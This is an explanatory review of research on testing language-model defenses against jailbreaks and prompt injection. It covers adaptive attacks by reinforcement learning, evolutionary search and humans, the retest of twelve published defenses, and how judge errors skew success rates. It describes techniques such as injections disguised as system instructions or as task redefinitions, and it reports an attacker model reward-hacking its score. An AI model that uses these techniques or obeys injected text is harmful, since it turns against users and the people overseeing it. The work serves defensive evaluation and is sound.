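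In the reinforcement learning attack used by Nasr and colleagues, an attacker model wrote an input, received the reply and a score, and tried again, for five rounds per session and 32 sessions per test case. A training algorithm then adjusted the attacker model's parameters to make high-scoring kinds of attempts more likely. The researchers also gave the attacker model the methods section of each defense's paper. This approach fails when the attacker model raises the score without achieving the goal, which is known as reward hacking. In one test, it learned to repeat a string many times, which earned a high score but revealed nothing about the defense. For this reason, the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand.

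Evolutionary search keeps a pool of earlier attempts. At each step, a program gives some of them, with their scores, to a language model, which writes new versions. The program keeps the best attempt of each of several types so the pool doesn't fill with near-copies of a single idea. If the score only records success or failure, the method amounts to random guessing, so Nasr and colleagues had a second language model rate each attempt from 1 to 10. Most runs stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. Results also varied widely between runs, so several short runs might work better than one long run.

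People can work out why an attempt failed and switch to a completely different idea, but they are slow and expensive, and their skill varies. On 29 scenarios that both human participants and evolutionary search attacked, the participants together succeeded on all 29, while the search succeeded on 69%. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

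### What the attacker can see

The choice of method depends on which of Nasr and colleagues' three levels of access the attacker has.

| Access level | What the attacker sees | Methods that work |
|---|---|---|
| Full internals ("white box") | Parameters, internal states, gradients and outputs | All four |
| Outputs with scores | Replies and the probabilities behind them | All except gradient search |
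| Outputs only | Replies | Evolutionary search, human exploration, and reinforcement learning if a judge can score the replies |

Anyone who downloads an open model has full access to it. A company that offers its model as a service decides whether customers see probabilities as well as text. In Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the reinforcement-learning attack used probabilities in its scoring, so that attack relied on more access than ordinary chat users have.

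Extra access can't hurt an attacker, who can ignore it. If an attack with full access does worse than one with less, the full-access attack is weak, and its failure is not evidence that the defense works. But a defense that fails against an attacker with full access may still hold against one with less. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) examined this possibility for image classifiers by testing nine defenses against adaptive attackers of varying strength who lacked full access.

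### Generic attacks and adapted ones

Developers of language-model defenses commonly run a published attack such as GCG, unchanged and with little compute, and report that it failed. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than the practice in image classification ten years earlier.

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) had already shown how much a little adaptation can achieve in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*. They used 50 requests from AdvBench and counted a success only when GPT-4, as judge, scored the reply 10 out of 10. They adapted the attack to each model but not to each request. Their main tools were a handwritten template and a random search, which makes small changes to a string at the end of the prompt and keeps those that make the model more likely to begin by agreeing. The search needs the model's output probabilities but not its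 gradients.

The effect of adaptation is clearest in GPT-4o and R2D2, a model that Mazeika and colleagues had trained to resist GCG.

| Attack | R2D2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Standard template | 8% | 0% |
| Standard template with search | 12% | Not much higher |
| Template adapted to the model | 90% | 72% |
| Adapted template with search | 100% | 100% |

A tester who stopped after the second row would have called both models robust, even after running an automated search. R2D2 had learned to refuse requests that had a string added to them, so the researchers gave it a prompt with a different structure. The template that worked on R2D2 was less effective on Llama 2, and no single method worked well on every model.

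Anthropic's service didn't show probabilities, but it let customers write the beginning of the model's reply. An attack using this feature succeeded on every request for all six Claude models tested. Strings found on GPT-4 and reused on Claude succeeded 96% to 100% of the time on four of the models and never on the other two. A safeguard's strength can thus depend on a feature of the service unrelated to the model's training.

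These rates come from repeated attempts, usually up to ten restarts per request and as many as 100 for Claude 2.1. GPT-4 also counted many of Claude 2.1's replies as successful attacks when they weren't. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures don't describe current ones. Andriushchenko and colleagues concluded that even a large set of static attacks, such as HarmBench's, can greatly overestimate robustness.

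JBShield, which detects jailbreaks from a model's internal representations, is a more recent case that resembles the thirteen image defenses. Its developers had tested it against a version of GCG modified to evade it and reported an attack success rate of 0%. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) developed an attack in three stages, each meant to correct the weaknesses of the one before. The final version had success rates of up to 53.4% against the detector and up to 30.7% against the complete defense.

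Tramèr and colleagues had concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each attack must be tuned to the defense it targets. AI agents now devise attack algorithms themselves, according to *Claudini* (2026), although so far they mostly recombine published ideas and need full access to a model.

### How large a budget to assume

Nasr and colleagues give the attacker ample computing power because they are asking whether a defense works at all. Athalye and colleagues had taken the same position, arguing that a defense is no more robust than another just because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. Computational difficulty protects a good cipher only because breaking it would take more computation than any existing technology can deliver.

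The objection to this view also comes from computer security. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) points to a long tradition of measuring security by the work factor, the computational effort needed to break a system. In that tradition, a weakness matters in practice only if attackers have the resources and a reason to exploit it. The paper accepts that an attacker may know the design, so the disagreement is about the attacker's resources. The paper presents its own question, how much effort each kind of attack takes, as a complement to the work of Nasr and colleagues.

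Tests on images limit how much an attack may change the picture, but text has no equivalent, so testers have to limit attacks in other ways. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for testing robustness, records three measures separately: the number of times the attack runs the model, the time elapsed and the amount of computation. An attacker with a downloaded model may care only about computation, while one using a commercial service may reach a query limit first.

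Feng and colleagues suggest using their estimate of the attempts needed for a target success rate τ as a measure of robustness, which they call Budget@τ. Their forecasting formula, rearranged, gives

Budget@τ ≈ n × [(1 − ASR@n) / (1 − τ)]^(1/α)

For the imaginary model with α = 0.2 and an ASR@100 of 39%, an attacker would need about 270 attempts per behavior to succeed on half of the behaviors, but about 850,000 to succeed on 90%. An attacker with unlimited attempts would succeed on nearly all of them.

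The unlimited-budget standard shows whether a defense can fail, but it can't rank two defenses that both fail. Measuring the cost of breaking each one can rank them and indicate which attackers each might deter. However, the measured cost is only an upper limit on what an attacker would need to spend, because it comes from the cheapest successful attack that anyone tried. If testers break a defense for $1,000, somebody else may find a way to do it for $10.

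Derya and Sunar's best attack on their own defense succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. The extra computation counts in the defense's favor if defenses are judged by how much computation an attack takes, but not if attackers are assumed to have unlimited resources. In that case only the 7% matters, and more effort might raise it. Because Derya and Sunar designed both the defense and the attack, an independent test would be more convincing.

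For many published defenses, the choice of standard makes little difference. Nasr and colleagues limited their evolutionary search to 800 queries per scenario. Where the search succeeded, the median number of queries to the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defense.

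## Twelve published defenses retested

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defenses. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Nasr and colleagues released the results in October 2025 and published them at USENIX Security 2026, a computer-security conference.

For each defense, the researchers picked the attack they expected to work best and followed the developers' own test procedure as far as they could. They tested the two defenses against jailbreaks on HarmBench, and eight of the ten defenses against prompt injection on AgentDojo. In AgentDojo, an agent carries out office tasks, such as reading messages or arranging travel, and some of the material it reads contains an injected instruction. The benchmark comes with fixed injection texts, so the researchers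 could compare one of these with injections that their search produced for each defense. They used 80 test cases, each combining a user's task with an attacker's goal.

| Defense | Kind | Meant to stop | Success rate of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompt | Prompt injection | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt | Prompt injection | 95% |
| RPO | Prompt | Jailbreaks | 98% |
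| Circuit breakers | Training | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | Prompt injection | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | Prompt injection | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filter | Prompt injection | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | Prompt injection | 94% |
| Model Armor | Filter | Prompt injection | 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | Prompt injection | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret | Prompt injection | Over 80% |
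| MELON | Secret | Prompt injection | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The figures for Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and the four filters come from an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the figures for MELON come from an agent running on Llama-3.3 70B. The figure for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy on the task the attacker wanted it to do.

### Defenses in the prompt

Some defenses leave the model as it is and change only the text around the request. Spotlighting marks up the prompt so that the model can distinguish the user's instructions from outside material. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material.

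With AgentDojo's fixed attack, Nasr and colleagues measured success rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. Their search-based attack succeeded at least 95% of the time on three of the four models they tried. The 1% is weak evidence for Spotlighting because it comes from MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection. Even without Spotlighting, the fixed attack succeeded only 5% of the time on that model. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack succeeded 30% of the time with no defense, 28% with Spotlighting and 21% with Prompt Sandwiching.

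Both methods put more emphasis on the user's task. This does not help when the injected instruction looks like part of that task, because the model can then follow it while appearing to do what the user asked.

RPO (robust prompt optimization) defends against jailbreaks with a system prompt. Its developers used a gradient search to find one that made the model refuse prompts generated by known attacks. On HarmBench, the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded against RPO 98% of the time, and a gradient-search attack succeeded 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference in the kinds of attack that worked with and without these prompt-based defenses.

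### Defenses in the training

Circuit breakers had already done badly against human testers and automated Crescendo, but the developers had good evidence that the mechanism worked. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), they began a harmful reply on the model's behalf and compared the internal states of Llama-3-8B with and without the defense. The states started to differ sharply at the tenth layer, before the model had added anything to the reply. But the reply in this test was plainly harmful from its first words. Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attack, which searched for prompts that avoided the defense, succeeded on every HarmBench behavior.

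Derya and Sunar report that a separate attack by Schwinn and Geisler also reached a 100% success rate on both models the developers had released. Schwinn and Geisler made only three changes to an attack from the developers' own evaluation. Their attack alters the numbers that represent the input inside the model, not the text itself, so it requires a copy of the model. The result from Nasr and colleagues is more worrying for a company that offers its model as a service, because their attack produces ordinary text.

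StruQ and MetaSecAlign train a model to treat retrieved text as data and ignore any instructions in it. StruQ had tested whether an attacker could make the model print a fixed phrase instead of doing its task. Under the same rules, the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded in every case. Most of the successful inputs were written to look like instructions from the system, which suggests that the model had learned to ignore only certain forms of instruction.

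MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's fixed attacks. The model is a further-trained version of Llama-3.3 70B, so the two are easy to compare. The training cut the fixed attack's success rate from 35% to 5%, but it cut the search's success rate only from 100% to 96%. It also raised the median number of queries before the first success from 14 to 37. The search therefore needed more queries but still nearly always succeeded, although the fixed attack's results suggested that the training had stopped most attacks.

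### Filters

Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are classifiers that run separately from the model, check text going into or out of it, and block anything they flag as an attack. The first three are small language models trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. Google sells Model Armor and has not published its design.

The table shows AgentDojo results for two of the four base models. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

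| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
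| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

PIGuard resisted the search best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it also nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent could finish. Nasr and colleagues doubt that its resistance would last if it were tuned to raise fewer false alarms. Many of the injections that got past the filters looked like everyday business text and contained no open attempt to override the user. A filter that checks only this text, and not the user's request, can't block it without also blocking a lot of harmless material.

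The search received each filter's verdict and confidence score after every attempt. An outside attacker may not get that information, so the rates for the filters reflect a well-informed attacker. The human participants did not see these scores but still produced 123 successful injections in the strictest filter setting.

In the GPT-5 Mini columns, the fixed attack never succeeded, even with no defense in place, so a developer who tested any of these defenses on that model would have measured a success rate of 0%. The search succeeded in 75% of cases on the undefended model. It also revealed differences that the fixed attack had not shown. Spotlighting, which made almost no difference on Gemini 2.5 Pro, lowered the search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini to 47%, a bigger drop than chance would normally produce in 80 cases. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini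 too, but they did not test this.

Putting a filter in front of a specially trained model mainly increased the number of queries the attacker needed. With Model Armor as the filter, the search succeeded 82% of the time on both Llama-3.3 70B and the specially trained MetaSecAlign, but the median number of queries rose from 22 on Llama to 70 on MetaSecAlign. With PIGuard, it succeeded 61% of the time on Llama and 64% on MetaSecAlign, and the median rose from 45 to 93. These medians exclude failed searches.

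### Defenses that rely on a secret

Data Sentinel and MELON test the incoming text with something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel gives the text to a separate detector model, along with a secret key and an instruction to repeat the key and ignore the text. If the detector fails to repeat the key, Data Sentinel treats the text as an attack. Its developers trained the detector against an attacker that adapted to it and reported that the detector missed almost no attacks.

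Nasr and colleagues gave the main model one text-classification task, such as judging the sentiment of a message, and had the attacker try to make it do another, such as spotting spam. The attack got past the detector in every case, and the model performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as without a defense. The successful inputs redefined the task in wording that the detector did not flag as an attack.

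At the start of training, the attacker model's attempts all failed. Around the middle, it found a few inputs that partly worked and quickly refined them into one that worked consistently. A tester with half the budget might have stopped too soon and wrongly confirmed the developers' claim.

MELON runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarize the retrieved material. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the instruction for it probably came from the material, so MELON raises an alarm. This check misses an injection that works in the first run but not in the second. On Llama-3.3 70B, the search found such injections by chance and succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON. When the researchers told the attacker model how MELON works, the rate rose to 95%.

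### The human competition

More than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges. In each challenge, participants wrote text that an agent would read in its material and watched its reasoning and actions as it ran. They saw a pseudonym instead of the model's name and were not told whether a defense was present, so they had less information than was available to the search. To encourage new ideas, the organizers gave more points for shorter attacks.

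Nasr and colleagues report that the participants beat every challenge. As a group, they also needed fewer queries than the search, which broke only 69% of the 29 scenarios that both attempted. However, the search ran only once on each scenario, while up to several hundred people could attempt each one, so a few restarts would probably have narrowed the gap.

Most individual submissions failed, however. Each defense was tested in two challenges with the same tasks, one with the defense and one without. MELON lowered the share of successful submissions on five of the six models in its challenge, in one case from 11.1% to 0.4%. The share rose on five of six models with PromptGuard, and it rose from 28.8% to 43.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash with Spotlighting.

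A filter that only blocks text is unlikely to make an agent easier to attack. More likely, different people attempted the two challenges in a pair, or some people reused an attack that had worked in the other challenge. Each pair also covered only one combination of tasks. The success rate per submission is therefore a poor measure of how much a defense helps.

The reported success rate is 0.0% in three of the challenges with a defense, which seems to contradict the claim that participants beat every challenge. Rounding could explain this if very few of the many submissions succeeded. The scoring rule could also explain it, because the competition required the agent to complete the user's task as well as the attacker's, while the comparison with the search counted only the attacker's task.

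### Fitting a defense to known attacks

Nasr and colleagues trace most of these failures to overfitting. The developers had built their defenses around known attacks and counted on those defenses to generalize. RPO's developers optimized its prompt against such attacks, and the developers of the three small filters trained the filters on them. In most machine learning, an overfitted model is still useful on inputs like its training examples, but an attacker has good reason to choose inputs unlike them. There are also few public attack examples to learn from.

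Overfitting explains the results for MetaSecAlign and PIGuard well, since both stopped nearly all the fixed attacks but far fewer of the new ones. It explains the results for Spotlighting, PromptGuard and Model Armor less well, because on Gemini 2.5 Pro they barely reduced the success of the fixed attack either. These three may have been fitted to other attacks, or they may be weak.

Nasr and colleagues also remark that defenses with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break, but their own AgentDojo results don't show this. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two defenses that stopped every fixed attack, PIGuard and MELON, also did best against the search, although MELON led the next defenses by only one percentage point. The fixed test greatly overstated the defenses' strength but still gave some indication of their order.

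Better evidence for overfitting comes from a later study that varied the training examples. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, trained the small open model Qwen3-4B to resist prompt injection. When they used only fixed attacks, an evolutionary search modeled on that of Nasr and colleagues still succeeded 50.0% of the time, compared with 57.5% on the untrained model. When they used varied attacks from an attacker model, the rate fell to 17.5%. (Two other figures reported for this second version are identical to those for a different experiment in the paper, so there may be a copying error.)

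Letting a program write the training attacks does not solve the problem by itself. In a pilot experiment, He and colleagues added training examples from an attacker model rewarded only for success. The attacker settled on two styles of attack and kept producing variations on them. After the training, the success rate of one family of attacks the model had not seen rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. He and colleagues conclude that the training did not help against unfamiliar attacks, although the average success rate across five families held back for testing fell from 33.3% to 19.6%. Two of those five use the attacker's two styles, so they may account for much of the improvement.

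Research on image classifiers supports the same conclusion. Nasr and colleagues note that training gave these models real protection only when it recomputed the attack against the current version of the model at every step, and even then, only against the kind of attack used.

### How far the figures reach

Nasr and colleagues did not set out to rank the defenses, and their figures can't be used for that because the benchmarks, base models and attacks differ. Making a model print a fixed phrase, getting an agent to send an e-mail and extracting harmful instructions also differ greatly in difficulty. A jailbreak defense can often protect the public by refusing, whereas a defense against prompt injection also has to let the agent finish the user's work.

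Choosing a different attack for each defense is less of a problem, because one successful attack is enough to show that a defense can fail, whether or not it would work on other defenses. The choice would mislead readers only if they treated the 71% for PIGuard and the 100% for circuit breakers as measurements on the same scale.

Most of the twelve defenses are academic methods or small classifiers, and Nasr and colleagues mainly tested each one on its own. Companies that run the most capable models combine several safeguards and can also suspend accounts, so these results don't give a failure rate for such systems. The researchers still consider filters useful as one part of a larger defense, because filters are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks.

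### A second measurement of the gap

He and colleagues also compared fixed and adaptive attacks on seven defenses, all of which Nasr and colleagues had tested in some form. For each defense, they ran several fixed attacks and six adaptive ones on AgentDojo and kept the highest success rate of each type. On Qwen3-4B, these rates averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones, a gap of 20.1 percentage points. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 points.

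| Defense on Qwen3-4B | Best fixed attack | Best adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 57.5% |
| Spotlighting | 45.7% | 52.5% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 25.5% | 27.5% |
| PromptGuard | 31.2% | 57.5% |
| Data Sentinel | 33.6% | 50.0% |
| PIGuard | 5.7% | 50.0% |
| MELON | 6.0% | 30.0% |
| MetaSecAlign | 4.5% | 25.0% |

Part of the gap between the fixed and adaptive results comes from the choice of test cases. He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive attacks on only 40, because adaptive attacks are resource-intensive. They chose cases in which a simple fixed attack had already succeeded against the undefended model. These cases were easier for the attacker, and the attack success rate against the undefended model also rose by 11.3 points.

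For PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, which looked strongest against fixed attacks, the average attack success rate rose from about 5% to 35%. For the other four defenses it rose from 34% to 47%, only slightly more than for the undefended model. The increase was therefore larger for the defenses that did best on the fixed test, as one would expect if they had overfitted to it.

The adaptive attacks succeeded much less often here than in the study by Nasr and colleagues. One likely reason is that the evolutionary search, the most successful attack on every defense in the table, had only 200 queries per case, compared with up to 800 in the earlier study. The small model may also have lacked the skill to carry out some of the attackers' tasks. The results for PIGuard also differ between the two studies. It was the most resistant filter on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but on Qwen3-4B the six adaptive attacks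 succeeded slightly more often on average with PIGuard (33.8%) than with no defense (32.1%). With only 40 cases, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

He and colleagues designed a defense, RETA, to correct the weaknesses they had found. Before each action, the model writes out whether the planned step follows from the user's request. An attacker model supplies the training examples and earns rewards for succeeding and for using strategies that earlier attacks did not cover. The defended model earns rewards both for resisting the attack and for finishing the user's task.

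None of the six adaptive attacks succeeded more than 7.5% of the time against RETA on Qwen3-4B, or more than 5% on Llama-3.1-8B. The 7.5% figure is three successes in 40 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 20%. On Llama, the average attack success rate was 3.75% against RETA, hardly different from 5.00% against MetaSecAlign. On Qwen3-4B, the agent finished the user's task less often with RETA (55.8% of the adaptive tests) than with MetaSecAlign (69.2%). In some of the attacks that succeeded against RETA, the model wrote that an instruction was untrustworthy and then carried it out. Only RETA's developers have reported these tests, just as most of the twelve defenses had been tested only by their developers before Nasr and colleagues attacked them.

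### JBShield and its replacement

JBShield computes two scores from the model's internal state, one for harmful content and one for signs of a jailbreak, and flags a prompt only if both are high. It had passed its developers' own adaptive test, which used a modified version of GCG. According to Derya and Sunar, the developers did not describe this version in detail or publish the code, so nobody could check how strong the attack had been.

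Derya and Sunar tried three attacks on Llama-3-8B, each with 100 HarmBench prompts. The first aimed only to stop the model from refusing, and it succeeded at most 6.1% of the time because JBShield flagged nearly every prompt. The second aimed only to avoid detection and reached 50.0%. The third combined the two aims and reached 53.4%. In the third attack, the score for harmful content always stayed below its threshold. JBShield's other score was always high, but that alone was not enough for it to flag a prompt.

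The third attack's advantage over the second disappears when we count all 100 prompts. Derya and Sunar calculate their rates only from the prompts for which the search produced a candidate, 94 for the second attack and 88 for the third. Each attack succeeded on 47 prompts. The third attack succeeded on 27 of the 100 prompts against the complete defense, which also alters the model's internal state when it detects harmful content or a jailbreak.

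Recalibrating the detector with different numbers of examples did not fix it. Attacks succeeded 43.6% to 64.1% of the time, and the rate did not fall steadily as the number of examples grew. The weakness therefore lies in the rule for combining the scores, not in a badly chosen threshold.

Derya and Sunar's replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), measures how closely the model's internal state matches a pattern associated with refusal, at three layers for each of the last five tokens of the prompt. RTV flags prompts whose 15 values resemble neither those of ordinary harmless requests nor those of plain harmful ones. It needs no examples of jailbreaks, which should protect it from overfitting to known attacks.

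RTV detected all 164 of the prompts that the third attack had produced against JBShield when its threshold was set to flag about 5% of legitimate prompts, and 81% of them when it was set to flag 1%. Two new attacks built with full knowledge of RTV succeeded 4% and 7% of the time. Derya and Sunar attribute these low rates to the fact that changing the model's internal state enough to prevent a refusal also makes that state look unusual. Successful attempts took relatively few steps, and most of the others used nearly all 600 allowed, so more computation of the same kind might not have helped much.

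RTV is much weaker against some attacks that nobody had adapted to it. It detected only 58% of the prompts from PAIR and 72% of those from another automated attack, AutoDAN. JBShield detected 77% and 97%, but its developers had calibrated it with examples of each attack. The model may still refuse a prompt that RTV misses. RTV held in the adaptive tests, but those covered only one model and only attacks that append a string of tokens. An attacker who knows about RTV would probably start with fluent prompts like PAIR's.

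### Designs that the retests left out

Some defenses against prompt injection change how the agent works instead of trying to recognize attacks. CaMeL and IPIGuard have the agent plan its actions before it reads any outside material. Nasr and colleagues left both out of their tests because an injection can't add a step to an existing plan, so the attack could not have succeeded in most of their test cases.

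This protection makes the agent less flexible. An agent with a fixed plan can't handle a request such as "do what my manager asks in her latest e-mail", because the right actions depend on what the e-mail says. He and colleagues also left these designs out of their comparison, because existing benchmarks contain too few tasks of this kind to test security and usefulness together. Nasr and colleagues recommend testing such defenses on tasks where the agent's next step depends at least partly on what it reads.

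## How scoring errors distort both kinds of result

A judge's mistakes can change the measured attack success rate as much as a change in the defense can. They also affect static and adaptive tests differently, so part of a measured gap between the two may come from the scoring.

### One attempt per behavior

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the size of the error. Let *a* be the true attack success rate. The judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it recognizes, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. If these rates are the same for all replies and each behavior gets one attempt, the expected result is

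measured ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Suppose a judge records 90% of successful attacks as successes (its TPR) and also records 5% of failed attacks as successes (its FPR). If the true success rate in a static test is 1%, the measured rate is 0.9% + 4.95% = 5.85%, and most of the recorded successes are false. If the true success rate of an adaptive attack is 90%, the same judge measures 81.5%. The errors raise the static rate and lower the adaptive one, which shrinks the gap from 89 percentage points to about 76. A judge exaggerates the gap only if it makes false positives more often on the adaptive attack's replies than on the static test's, or has more chances to make them.

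A judge's error rates vary between models and attacks, and its overall accuracy can hide this. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems with the same true success rate of 50%. The judge is right about 80% of the replies from each, yet it measures a success rate of 46% for the first and 60% for the second. These figures imply a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% for the first system, and 90% and 30% for the second.

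In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang and colleagues found that success rates for the same attack outputs changed substantially with the judge. Changing the judge can even reverse which of two models appears more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues point to results from Andriushchenko and colleagues, whose attack succeeded on 24% of requests for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

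A tester who knows the error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

a = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This turns the 5.85% back into 1%. But if the tester believes the FPR is 4% when it is 5%, the corrected rate is 2.2%, more than twice the true rate. Estimating an FPR of about 5% to within one percentage point requires labeling roughly 1,800 failed attacks by hand.

Few studies check that many. *ATTCK-R* (2026) compared its judge, gpt-oss-20b, with labels that two doctoral students in cybersecurity had given to 279 conversations. The judge's FPR was about 12%, and it missed about 15% of real successes. From these error rates, the paper derives a margin of about 2.5 percentage points on the success rate. But by the formula, the error is that small only when the true success rate is between about 35% and 54%. An attack that never worked would have a measured success rate of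 about 12%.

### False successes over many attempts

When testers report ASR@N, a single false positive among the N replies makes a behavior count as a success. If an attack never works and the judge's errors are independent, the share of behaviors with at least one false positive is 1 − (1 − FPR)^N.

| False-positive rate | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
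| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% | almost 100% |

A judge with a false positive rate of 1% looks excellent on single replies, but after 100 failed attempts on each behavior, it would score 63% of the behaviors as broken. Missed successes matter less as attempts add up. A judge that detects only 60% of real successes will still detect at least one out of five 99% of the time. Repeated attempts therefore push measured success rates upward, a problem that a static test with one attempt per behavior avoids.

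For each average FPR, the table gives an upper limit on the share of behaviors wrongly counted as successes, because real errors cluster. A plain refusal is easy to judge, while replies to certain requests may mislead the judge repeatedly. Even so, success rates after many attempts need careful checking. Feng and colleagues measured a 97.6% success rate on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after 1,000 attempts per behavior, and a uniform FPR of 0.4% would produce about the same figure with no real successes.

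*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) looked for this effect in real replies. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models with 100 HarmBench behaviors, and a judge based on StrongREJECT flagged replies as harmful. People then rated 6,642 of the flagged replies and found only 1,437 (22%) harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies in one place.) In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false positives and the lowest afterwards.

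The correction multiplies the success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are really harmful. This is reasonable if an attack stops at the first flagged reply, but too severe if the attack collects several. If 22% of flagged replies are really harmful and the judge's errors are independent, ten flagged replies to the same request have a 92% chance of including at least one harmful reply. The researchers themselves recommend collecting several flagged replies per behavior.

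They also gave the flagged replies to four other judges, including HarmBench's own. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, these judges did little better than chance. This doesn't measure their accuracy on all replies, because the sample contained only replies that another judge had flagged and left out the many plain refusals that any judge would classify correctly. *MetaBreak* (2025) checked the judge from a benchmark called SORRY-Bench on several attacks and found some errors, but considered it reasonably reliable overall. The judge made no errors on one weak attack, whose failures were typically direct refusals.

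### Attacks that exploit the judge

An adaptive attack keeps the candidate prompts with the highest scores. If a judge makes scoring errors, the search will also keep prompts whose replies the judge scored too high, and later rounds will produce more like them. This selection inflates only adaptive results, since fixed prompts aren't revised in response to scores.

A model used as a judge may accept replies with no real content. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that GPT-4o accepted replies consisting only of punctuation up to 35% of the time. GPT-4o was grading answers to ordinary questions, so the figure does not apply to jailbreaks, but Chouldechova and colleagues describe a similar problem in a jailbreak study. The judge counted replies containing only an end-of-text marker as successes, and the researchers had to filter them out.

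*A Coin Flip for Safety* included a version of GCG that uses a judge's verdicts to guide its search. For the attacks whose progress the paper tracked, human ratings of harmfulness did not clearly rise as the search went on. But people rated only flagged replies, so the attacks may still have produced a larger number of harmful replies as they improved.

The retests of published defenses faced the same risk. When Nasr and colleagues attacked RPO and circuit breakers, they guided the search partly by the score from HarmBench's classifier. Their success rates of 98% and 100% would be doubtful if they rested on that classifier alone, but the researchers also checked the successful attacks by hand.

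An easier precaution is to use one model to guide the search and another to judge the result. Chouldechova and colleagues tried this with the attack that varies decoding settings, and the success rate was only modestly lower than when the final judge also guided the search. Either the judge's errors added little to the success rate, or the two models made the same errors because they had the same kind of training.

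*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that judges often make the same errors. For some behaviors, they agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong by human standards. On replies that all the other judges had misclassified, the remaining judge's accuracy was as low as 17%. Requiring several judges to agree therefore removes some false positives, but not those they share.

A judge can also be consistent without being accurate. *LatentBreak* (2025) calls HarmBench's judge reliable because success rates hardly changed across three random seeds, but a judge that made the same mistakes every time would also produce stable rates.

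These errors are less likely with prompt injection, because a program can often check whether the agent took the forbidden action. Nasr and colleagues still found cases in their human competition where the automatic check failed, and they had people rule on appeals. Participants presumably appealed only when the program had recorded their attack as a failure, so the appeals would have corrected missed successes but not false successes.

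### Real successes that judges miss

*A Coin Flip for Safety* could not measure how often its first judge missed a harmful reply, because nobody rated the replies that judge had marked as safe. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, found that some judges miss most harmful replies. She combined 100 harmful requests with nine known types of jailbreak and collected two open models' replies to all 900 prompts. Eight judge models then sorted the same replies into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish.

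For the first model, judges labeled between 1.0% and 24.8% of replies as compliance. For the second, Llama-3.1-8B labeled no replies as compliance, while Claude Opus 5 labeled 19.9% that way. Llama-3.1-8B's labels still matched those of the reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 78.0% of the second model's replies. Most of those replies were refusals, so a judge could match the reference most of the time without labeling any as compliance.

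The three smallest judges, with 8 or 9 billion parameters, mostly labeled compliant replies as evasions. Bin Safi's instructions described an evasion as a reply that retreats into fiction, general education or disclaimers without giving harmful detail, but several of the jailbreaks ask for a harmful answer in one of those forms. The reference judge found 26 compliant replies from the first model to prompts with a fictional frame, while Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B labeled none of them compliant. A judge with this weakness lowers the measured success rate of disguised requests, which many adaptive attacks use, but has much less effect on a static test of plain requests. It can therefore hide a real gap between adaptive and static results.

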